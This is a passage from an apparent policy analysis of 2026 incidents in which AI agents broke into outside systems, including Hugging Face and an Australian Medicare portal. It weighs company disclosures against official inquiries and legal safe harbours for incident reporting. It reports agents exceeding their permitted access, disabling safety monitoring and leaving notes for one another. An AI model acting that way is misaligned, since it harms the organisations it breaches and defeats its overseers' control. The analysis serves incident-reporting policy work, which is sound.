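| California attorney general | By 6 September | Subpoena, then lawsuit | Details of cybersecurity incidents and risks | The count of more than 80; a lawsuit on 16 November |
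| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Date not public; confirmed 30 September | Compulsory demands | Dangers to consumers at several developers | No known findings |
| Coalition of 15 states | August | Joint request | Information about Hugging Face and preservation of records | None known |
| Senator Hawley's subcommittee | 9 September | Letter; could subpoena | 16 answers and internal records by 1 October | None known |

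### Why did OpenAI tell Australia so late?

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

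The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, 92 days after the break-in. At most 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, it took at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government.

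The false murder tip in Philadelphia took almost as long to reach the public, but nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic detected it. In the Medicare case, a legal deadline that started at discovery would have led to earlier notice. If the limit had been 15 days, as in California, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

The tabled messages also show that the government was slow to act on OpenAI's email. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it in a routine daily check about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office four days after that. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but the government's delays also mattered, and a company's report could not have shown them. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the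 breach before they were ready to.

### What did OpenAI concede at the hearing?

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September. On 6 October a joint select committee that was already examining AI policy questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). An Australian committee would have had trouble enforcing a summons against someone in California.

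Kwon's apology preceded the questioning. OpenAI had released his opening statement beforehand, and in it he admitted that the company "should have handled our response better", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's report.

The committee learned more from Kwon's other answers. He said OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that both choices were mistakes. He also agreed that Australia might never have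 discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

That last concession matters most for incident reporting because it means that, for at least 29 days, Australia could probably have learned of a break-in at its own agency only from OpenAI. During that time, the flaw in the portal was presumably still there for someone else to find, since Services Australia did not know about it.

Kwon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some of the findings in OpenAI's email would have taken work to establish, such as the absence of any evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the findings later. A witness who speaks for the whole company can also admit that it was wrong without revealing who made the decision, and Kwon's reported answers don't identify who decided to wait, when senior managers found out, or whether lawyers had a say.

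Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even before it fully understands an incident. He said that the previous week, for example, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account, but the state government could easily have contradicted it. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, so the review could miss anything earlier.

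### A narrow question to Anthropic

At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems. He said Anthropic would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found one.

By then, Anthropic had known for eight days about the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it did not tell the police until the next day. Orr's answer was consistent with this, because the tip did not involve Australia. But the case shows what "a matter of days" had meant in practice, and the committee might have pressed him on it if it had known.

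### What stayed closed?

The public now has OpenAI's email, the government's messages and Kwon's testimony. It does not appear to have OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, the agent's transcript or the supporting evidence OpenAI offered to show Services Australia. It also lacks a full list of the other organisations involved. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age.

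The hearing was public, and the accounts of it mention no closed session, but the committee seems to have relied on what OpenAI chose to tell it. The tabled documents came from the government's files, so they can show what OpenAI sent but not what its staff said to one another before sending it.

The Australian government has since set up a task force, ordered a rapid review of the incident and considered whether the break-in violated Australian law. It is also considering making it compulsory to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome such a requirement. Information Age expects the incident to strengthen the case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

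### What did California's subpoenas produce?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in by 6 September. He had unusual leverage over OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he and OpenAI signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Later in September, Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

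On 30 September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that does not require a lawsuit. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

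Bonta sued 47 days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state claims it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained only general descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

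Both accounts could be true, since a company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents investigators want. But the messages to outsiders that the state describes could reveal little about internal decisions, even without redactions. If the state's description is accurate, the subpoenas had not yet produced the emails or chat messages that would show what managers knew.

The investigation did obtain the count of more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI supplied that number, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it, but it is still the best available evidence of how often OpenAI's agents escaped its control. The count can't be compared directly with the 100 or more organisations OpenAI had notified, because one loss of control may affect several organisations or none.

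The lawsuit could produce more information than the subpoenas did. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that a settlement could prevent this. Bonta might reasonably drop the case in exchange for better safeguards and a payment, and the public would then learn little more about what happened in July.

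### The FTC and the other states

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A senior official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The commission can compel companies to produce documents, answer written questions and testify, but it usually keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates. The public learned from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company had received a compulsory demand in October.

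An inquiry into several companies could answer questions that California's case against one company can't, such as whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than its rivals do. But outsiders would benefit only if the FTC published its findings, and Myrow notes that the agency's investigations can take years.

In August, 15 states jointly asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also demanded that it preserve its records, which may prove more useful than the questions because later inquiries can't use deleted logs and messages. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads the coalition, but Democrats won her office in November, so her successor will decide whether to press the request.

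Florida's attorney general has tried to go further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### What can Congress demand?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman on 9 September on behalf of a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked 16 questions and requested records about OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of rogue agents.

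These subjects were well chosen, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. But OpenAI did not have to answer Hawley's letter, and there is no public sign that it did. Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail", but this was before Hawley's deadline and describes earlier demands.

Hawley's party will lose control of the Senate, and with it the subcommittee, on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will then hold subpoena power in both chambers. In late November, the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive had become involved in a scandal, dominated the list of planned investigations. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety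 incidents, but nobody is known to have scheduled a hearing on this.

The new AI safety caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. It might get answers sooner than a committee would. But a caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it would depend on companies' goodwill, as METR and Redwood did.

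### How do the three kinds of inquiry compare?

In this table, "shown" means that a case from 2026 supports the judgement, and "expected" means that it rests only on legal powers.

| | Company reports | Commissioned reviews | Official inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 day from identifying the agents to acknowledgement at OpenAI; 6 days from detection to publication at Anthropic (shown) | 28 days from agreed terms to publication (shown) | Hearing within two weeks of disclosure in Australia; at least 71 days from investigation to lawsuit in California (shown) |
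| Technical detail | High, on subjects the company chooses (shown) | High, within the agreed scope (shown) | Low so far (shown); could rise with access to logs and staff (expected) |
| Power to compel documents | Not needed, since the company holds them | None; reviewers could only ask (shown) | Strong (expected); a disputed and apparently thin response in California (shown) |
| Independence | None | Partial; OpenAI set the dates and could redact (shown) | Independent of the company, but with political interests (shown) |
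| Publication | Company decides (shown) | Company can remove non-public details (shown) | Immediate at a hearing (shown); often delayed or confidential elsewhere (expected) |
| Consequences | Repairs and pauses the company chooses (shown) | Advice and public pressure (shown) | An apology and a lawsuit (shown); court orders and penalties (expected) |

Company reports look faster here than they were, because the figures count from when a company detected an incident or identified its agents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days just to notify the affected agency. The Australian hearing was quick partly because the committee was already studying AI. A new panel would have needed time to appoint members and hire staff.

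The strongest argument for company reports and commissioned reviews is their technical detail. No official inquiry has published anything nearly as detailed as OpenAI's 37 pages or METR and Redwood's 91. Prosecutors and politicians have not yet had to reconstruct the actions of 700 agents from raw logs, and they would struggle to do so.

The European Commission might eventually do better on this point, because it can now require access to a model. Its experts could then independently test OpenAI's claims about its new monitoring. But this power may not cover a model that has never been on the market, so the advantage is still unproven.

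### Are official accounts more reliable?

An official account is not necessarily more accurate than a company's. California says in its complaint that OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own staff found Hugging Face credentials and then contacted Hugging Face. The state may have relied on something OpenAI told it privately, but its version leaves out that OpenAI made the connection itself.

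The complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, it could give the wrong impression, because OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Pennsylvania's press release makes a clearer mistake when it says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, because the prototype was for internal use.

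Some of this is expected, because a complaint sets out one side's case and OpenAI has yet to answer it in court. Officials also have their own interests. Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring a year before he sued it, so he may want to show that he was not too lenient. But California also benefits financially from AI companies. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and that half of the venture capital behind that came from deals linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Australia's government wants AI companies to invest there, and the tabled messages raise questions about its own response.

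These interests differ from OpenAI's, which is useful. OpenAI had no reason to publicise the 80 losses of control, and the Australian government had little reason to publicise its nine-day delay, but both became public because someone outside the organisation asked.

### Do inquiries make companies less candid?

OpenAI points to the reports it has already published. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified. At least four groups of US officials have asked OpenAI about the same break-in. Each new request takes time from lawyers and engineers, some of whom could otherwise be fixing the systems involved.

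The count of 80 illustrates the concern about candour. OpenAI gave it to the attorney general, and it became the most quoted number in a lawsuit against the company. The next developer asked for such a count will have good reason to define "loss of control" as narrowly as it can. It might also decide not to keep a central list of incidents, which would make incidents harder to count and prevent.

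Companies have so far shown little sign of no longer disclosing incidents. OpenAI reported in October, after receiving the subpoena, that agents had disabled safety monitoring. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip after officials had confirmed the FTC's investigation, but it was also about to publish a prospectus, which gave it a separate reason to be open. It is too early to know how companies will respond to the lawsuit itself, and disclosures could become less detailed even if companies make them as often.

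Bonta asked OpenAI for details of every incident and Hawley asked how staff had handled them, neither of which the company had published. The complaint about duplication is still right about what inquiries have received, since by the state's account OpenAI answered the subpoenas largely with material that was already public. Officials could avoid most of the real duplication by starting from the existing technical reports and concentrating on decisions.

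The best reason for official inquiries is to explain those decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". He thought METR and Redwood had done a good job but had hardly touched on the company's organisational failures. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say why on-call staff let the tests continue on 27 June, or who decided to wait before telling Australia.

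Supporters of compulsion slightly overstate their case when they argue that only legal force can settle such questions. Kwon gave reasons at a hearing he seems to have attended willingly, and people familiar with the German wiki case told Reuters how long OpenAI had known. But Kwon chose what to explain, and OpenAI can dispute what anonymous sources say. Internal messages from the time and testimony under oath are much harder to dismiss, and a company facing several lawsuits is unlikely to provide either unless it has to.

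The evidence from 2026 does not yet prove that compelling companies to disclose information works. The Australian hearing, where OpenAI apparently cooperated by choice, revealed more about the company's reasoning than California's subpoenas are known to have. The argument for compulsion therefore rests mainly on powers that officials have not yet fully used. California's lawsuit will be the first real test, if it reaches discovery.

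## Would legal protection for those who report produce better reports?

Legal protection would probably bring in more reports of near-misses. It is harder to justify for break-ins by AI agents, because the organisations whose systems were entered may need the same facts to claim compensation. The details that help other developers prevent a similar incident can also help someone sue or prosecute the company that reported them.

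A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports as the rule requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons for AI from reporting systems in other fields, including aviation and cybersecurity. Three US systems in those fields protect different things.

| | NASA's aviation system | Accident-investigation reports | CIRCIA, the cyber-incident reporting act |
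|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else | Government investigators | An organisation that has suffered a cyber incident |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Not applicable | 72 hours, once the final rule takes effect |
| What the law protects | The reporter, from fines and licence suspension | The investigators' conclusions, from use in damages suits | The report, from use in court and in most enforcement |
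| What stays exposed | Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents | The factual findings | The organisation's other records |

### What does a pilot gain by reporting?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody other than their regulator, so NASA collects and analyses the reports. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone can report an actual or potential hazard. NASA removes identifying details. It sends the part of the form that names the reporter back to them as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. A federal regulation, quoted in NASA slides (2021), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

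The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source. It can then record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
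- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A similar system for AI would therefore have protected someone who reported the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, but probably not someone who reported the July break-in, which was closer to an accident and arguably involved a crime.

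The words "should have been aware" in the FAA's last condition would also be useful in an AI law. California's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Under the FAA's wording, Anthropic could have lost its protection for the April break-in by waiting so long to search the transcripts.

### Why can't a claimant quote the crash investigators?

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US aviation accidents. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* limits this ban to the Board's own report, which sets out the probable cause. Claimants may use the investigators' separate factual reports. The family of someone who died in a crash can rely on the investigators' measurements, but needs its own expert to argue what caused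 the crash.

Courts enforce the ban. In a helicopter case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a judge threw out a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The same ban covers reports by the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of permissible testimony*.

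These rules protect official investigations, but no public body yet investigates agent incidents in this way. If one did, the ban would let its staff say plainly that a company's decision caused a break-in without also deciding a lawsuit.

The rules for cockpit recordings may be more immediately useful. A court can let a party obtain an unpublished recording if the party needs it for a fair trial, but must then restrict its use to the case and keep it from anyone who does not need it. An agent's transcript is a similar moment-by-moment record, and it may contain things the developer has good reason to keep private, such as details of its training methods. Courts could give claimants access to transcripts on the same terms.

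### What would CIRCIA protect?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. They will have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These requirements are not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

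The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* already contains the Act's protections. No US court or authority may receive a report as evidence, and the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand it. The same applies to drafts and other documents that an organisation creates solely to prepare the report. Governments may not use information obtained only from the report to regulate or punish the organisation, unless they accept reports to CISA as satisfying their own reporting rules. The organisation also keeps legal privilege when it files a report, although it would usually lose it by sharing a privileged document with a regulator.

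These protections are limited. Claimants can still obtain a company's logs, emails and other records. They can also obtain a root-cause analysis that the company needs for its own purposes, such as deciding whether to restart training, because it was not written solely for the report. Federal officials may use a report to investigate a crime arising from the incident, but they would have to prove the case with other evidence.

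CIRCIA also gives organisations less protection if they keep withholding information. Under the U.S. Code, CISA can ask an organisation about an incident it appears not to have reported, and an organisation that answers keeps its protection. If CISA receives no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena and may share what it learns from the subpoena with regulators and prosecutors.

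Copying this law for AI is difficult because Congress wrote it for organisations that have been attacked. It makes sense to protect a hospital that reports a hacker. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and giving OpenAI the same protection would be a much bigger concession than protecting a victim.

### Does protection increase reporting?

There is little good evidence either way. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, an article from a pilots' association, says that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver. That suggests the waiver encourages reporting, but it does not show how many pilots would have reported anyway. It is even weaker evidence about the quality of reports, since a pilot who wants the waiver needs a receipt with the right date and gains no extra protection by writing a more useful report.

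In 1979 the FAA moved to narrow the waiver, despite objections that it would lose safety information as a result. Comparing the programme's reports from before and after then could provide a better test, although researchers would have to allow for changes in air traffic and in how many pilots knew about the programme. CIRCIA can't yet provide evidence because its reporting rule is not in force.

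The evidence that legal duties work is slightly better, since Amir and colleagues found less concealment of cyberattacks among companies incorporated in states that require them to notify the attorney general. That comparison does not show whether adding protection would have reduced concealment further.

In the 2026 disclosures, OpenAI described its agents' actions at length even though it had no safe harbour, but it wrote little about why staff let the tests continue. This suggests that legal protection is most likely to improve reports on the reasons for staff decisions, where a frank answer could be most damaging in court.

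### Can a smaller penalty deter just as well?

A company that can avoid punishment by reporting may have less reason to be careful. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this need not happen if penalties for those who report are reduced by the right amount.

Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $50 million, so its expected fine is $10 million. Now suppose the authority lets any company that reports itself pay a fixed $10 million instead. A company that cares only about its average cost loses nothing by reporting, and breaking the rule costs it as much as before. It therefore still has reason to commit a violation that would gain it $12 million, but not one that would gain it $8 million. A company that dislikes risk would accept a fixed payment slightly above $10 million to avoid the chance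 of a $50 million fine.

Suppose a company that breaks a rule pays *r* if it reports the violation, and otherwise has a chance *p* of being caught and fined *s*. The company reports when *r* is no greater than *ps*, the fine it can expect if it doesn't report. Setting *r* equal to *ps* produces reports without changing who breaks the rule, because the expected penalty stays the same.

Self-reporting saves the authority money because it does not have to investigate companies that have already confessed. Suppose 10 of 100 companies break the rule and an inspection costs $1 million. To catch 20% of violators without self-reporting, the authority inspects 20 companies for $20 million. With self-reporting, the 10 violators come forward and the authority inspects a fifth of the other 90, for $18 million. But all 10 violators now make payments, instead of the 2 that inspections would catch on average,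 and processing payments also costs money. In this example, the saving disappears if each payment costs more than $250,000 to process.

The right payment depends on how likely the authority is to find out without a confession. With a 5% chance of detection it would be $2.5 million, and with an 80% chance, $40 million. Kaplow and Shavell therefore favour a large discount for someone who confesses when the authorities know little, and a small one when they already have substantial evidence. On that principle, Anthropic would have earned a larger discount than OpenAI in July, because most of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered were unaware of it, whereas Hugging Face was already investigating.

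Complete immunity would let a company that always reports break the rule without paying a penalty. The FAA's waiver comes close to this, so it matters that the FAA excludes deliberate violations and anyone with a recent record of violations.

The result is harder to apply to AI developers for three reasons. The first is that a company often knows its own chance of being caught better than the authority does. Suppose the authority sets the payment for those who report at $10 million, but a developer knows that its victim has noticed nothing and puts its chance of being caught at 5%. With a $50 million penalty for those who are caught, the developer expects to pay only $2.5 million by staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell recognise that people in this position may not report, so the best-hidden incidents would tend to stay hidden.

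Fines are also a small part of what disclosure costs. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so the equivalent payment at a 20% chance of detection would be $200,000. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the developer $100 million and exposure cost $400 million. If that developer saw a 10% chance of discovery, it would disclose only if disclosure cost less than $40 million. A safe harbour would have to remove more than $60 million of the cost, which would be impossible without limiting lawsuits. Doing so would also make it worthwhile for the developer to search its old transcripts.

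The third problem, which follows from the second, is that a safe harbour could leave victims with less compensation. Kaplow and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer of money that costs society nothing, so their result does not depend on who receives it. Damages, however, compensate the injured party. If a safe harbour reduced Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI, the law might still deter harm, but Hugging Face would bear more of its own loss so that OpenAI would report candidly.

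### Why start with near-misses?

According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. The two recommendations support each other. A near-miss report is useful because it arrives before anyone has been hurt, but the absence of harm also makes it easy for a company to keep the event to itself.

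Current state laws do little to collect such reports. The federal agencies' channels for reporting near-misses are voluntary, and a voluntary guide cannot stop a court from admitting a report as evidence. Congress or a state legislature would have to provide that protection.

Protecting near-miss reports disadvantages other people less than protecting reports of break-ins, because a near-miss usually leaves nobody with a claim for compensation. But if a break-in followed months later, the victim could not use the earlier report to help prove that the company had been warned. CIRCIA's approach limits that loss, because the victim could still obtain the logs and internal messages from the time. On balance, protecting near-miss reports seems worthwhile. A protected report from OpenAI in May might have given outsiders a chance to prevent the July break-in, which would have helped Hugging Face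 more than better evidence afterwards.

### How far does the aviation comparison hold?

Many airlines and private pilots fly similar aircraft under similar rules. If 50 crews report nearly landing on the wrong runway at the same airport, investigators can look for a common cause and publish a summary that doesn't reveal which crews were involved. Frontier AI has only a few developers. If a summary said that agents in separate training runs had left notes for one another in shared software, people in the industry might quickly guess whose agents they were, even without the company's name. Removing the technical details as well would leave other developers with little to learn from.

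A reporting system for AI companies therefore could not rely on anonymity as much as NASA's does. Companies would need to know in advance how the government could use a report even if everyone guessed who had written it. CIRCIA is a better model here because its limits on the use of a report do not depend on keeping the organisation's identity secret.

NASA's separation from the regulator would also be hard to reproduce. NIST is the obvious candidate to receive reports, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which put export controls on two Anthropic models in June. A developer might reasonably doubt that NIST would keep a report from the rest of the department.

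Even a few developers could supply enough near-misses to reveal patterns, because they run so many tests. These events may be harder to compare than two aircraft approaches to the same runway, however, because each developer uses its own models and infrastructure.

The case for immunity is also weaker for AI than for aviation. When two aircraft nearly collide, the crews may be the only people who know what they saw and misunderstood, so the FAA has to persuade them to talk. An AI developer's computers can record an agent's every action, and a law can require the developer to keep and search those records without offering anything in return. But the records cannot fully show why a tired responder decided that an alert could wait. That information is closer to what NASA learns from pilots, which suggests that a reporting system for AI should accept protected reports from individual employees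 as well as from companies.

### Would protection shield negligence?

Legal protection could produce better reports if it covered the facts as well as the report. Under CIRCIA, a claimant can still question engineers and obtain their messages, so a careless company can still be held liable. The claimant loses the report's summary and may have to spend more to reconstruct it, a cost that matters more when the claimant is a small business than when it is a state attorney general.

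The FAA's exclusion of deliberate violations would be harder to apply. OpenAI chose to restart its cybersecurity evaluations in July, but nobody at the company is known to have intended what followed. Almost every agent incident would qualify for protection if "inadvertent" referred to the outcome, but very few would if it referred to the decision. Legislators could avoid much of this argument by withholding protection from a company that ignored a known warning.

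### What would affected parties learn?

Confidential reporting can exclude the people with the most at stake. Even in aviation, manufacturers take part in accident investigations and comment on the final report, while pilots and bereaved families rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over, according to AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*.

AI developers could create a similar imbalance. If OpenAI had filed a protected report on the Medicare break-in with a US agency in August, it could have met its legal duty while Services Australia still knew nothing about the break-in. The obvious remedy is to protect a report only if the company promptly notifies the affected party, with enough detail for that party to check its own systems. The party could use the notice in court, but the notice could be a short factual warning and need not include the company's analysis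 of its mistakes.

The public might also learn less. A law like CIRCIA would not protect reports that a company publishes voluntarily. A company that could explain everything to an agency in confidence would have less reason to publish a detailed account that its opponents could read. An agency could publish its own summaries, as NASA does, but there are so few developers that readers would sometimes identify the company.

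Reports need not come only from developers, either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that also take information from users, victims and others who know about an incident. The moderator of the German wiki could have reported to such a system in June, even without knowing whose agents were editing the site.

### Could an agency handle the reports?

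A generous safe harbour would encourage developers to report every minor irregularity in case one later turned out to matter. Even a few developers could then file too many reports, because a single developer can run hundreds of thousands of tests. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would fall under its proposed CIRCIA rule, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

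An agency would also need people who could recognise the important reports. NASA says its staff include retired controllers, mechanics and both active and retired pilots. Many of the people with comparable knowledge of frontier training either work for the companies that would file the reports or have recently left them.

Kaplow and Shavell note that reports of acts that do very little harm may not be worth the cost of processing them. For AI agents, a sensible rule would require developers to file an individual report within days when an agent reaches an outside system or disables a monitor, and let them submit lesser near-misses in regular batches. Each batch could consist mainly of counts and short descriptions, with developers keeping the transcripts in case the agency asked for them.
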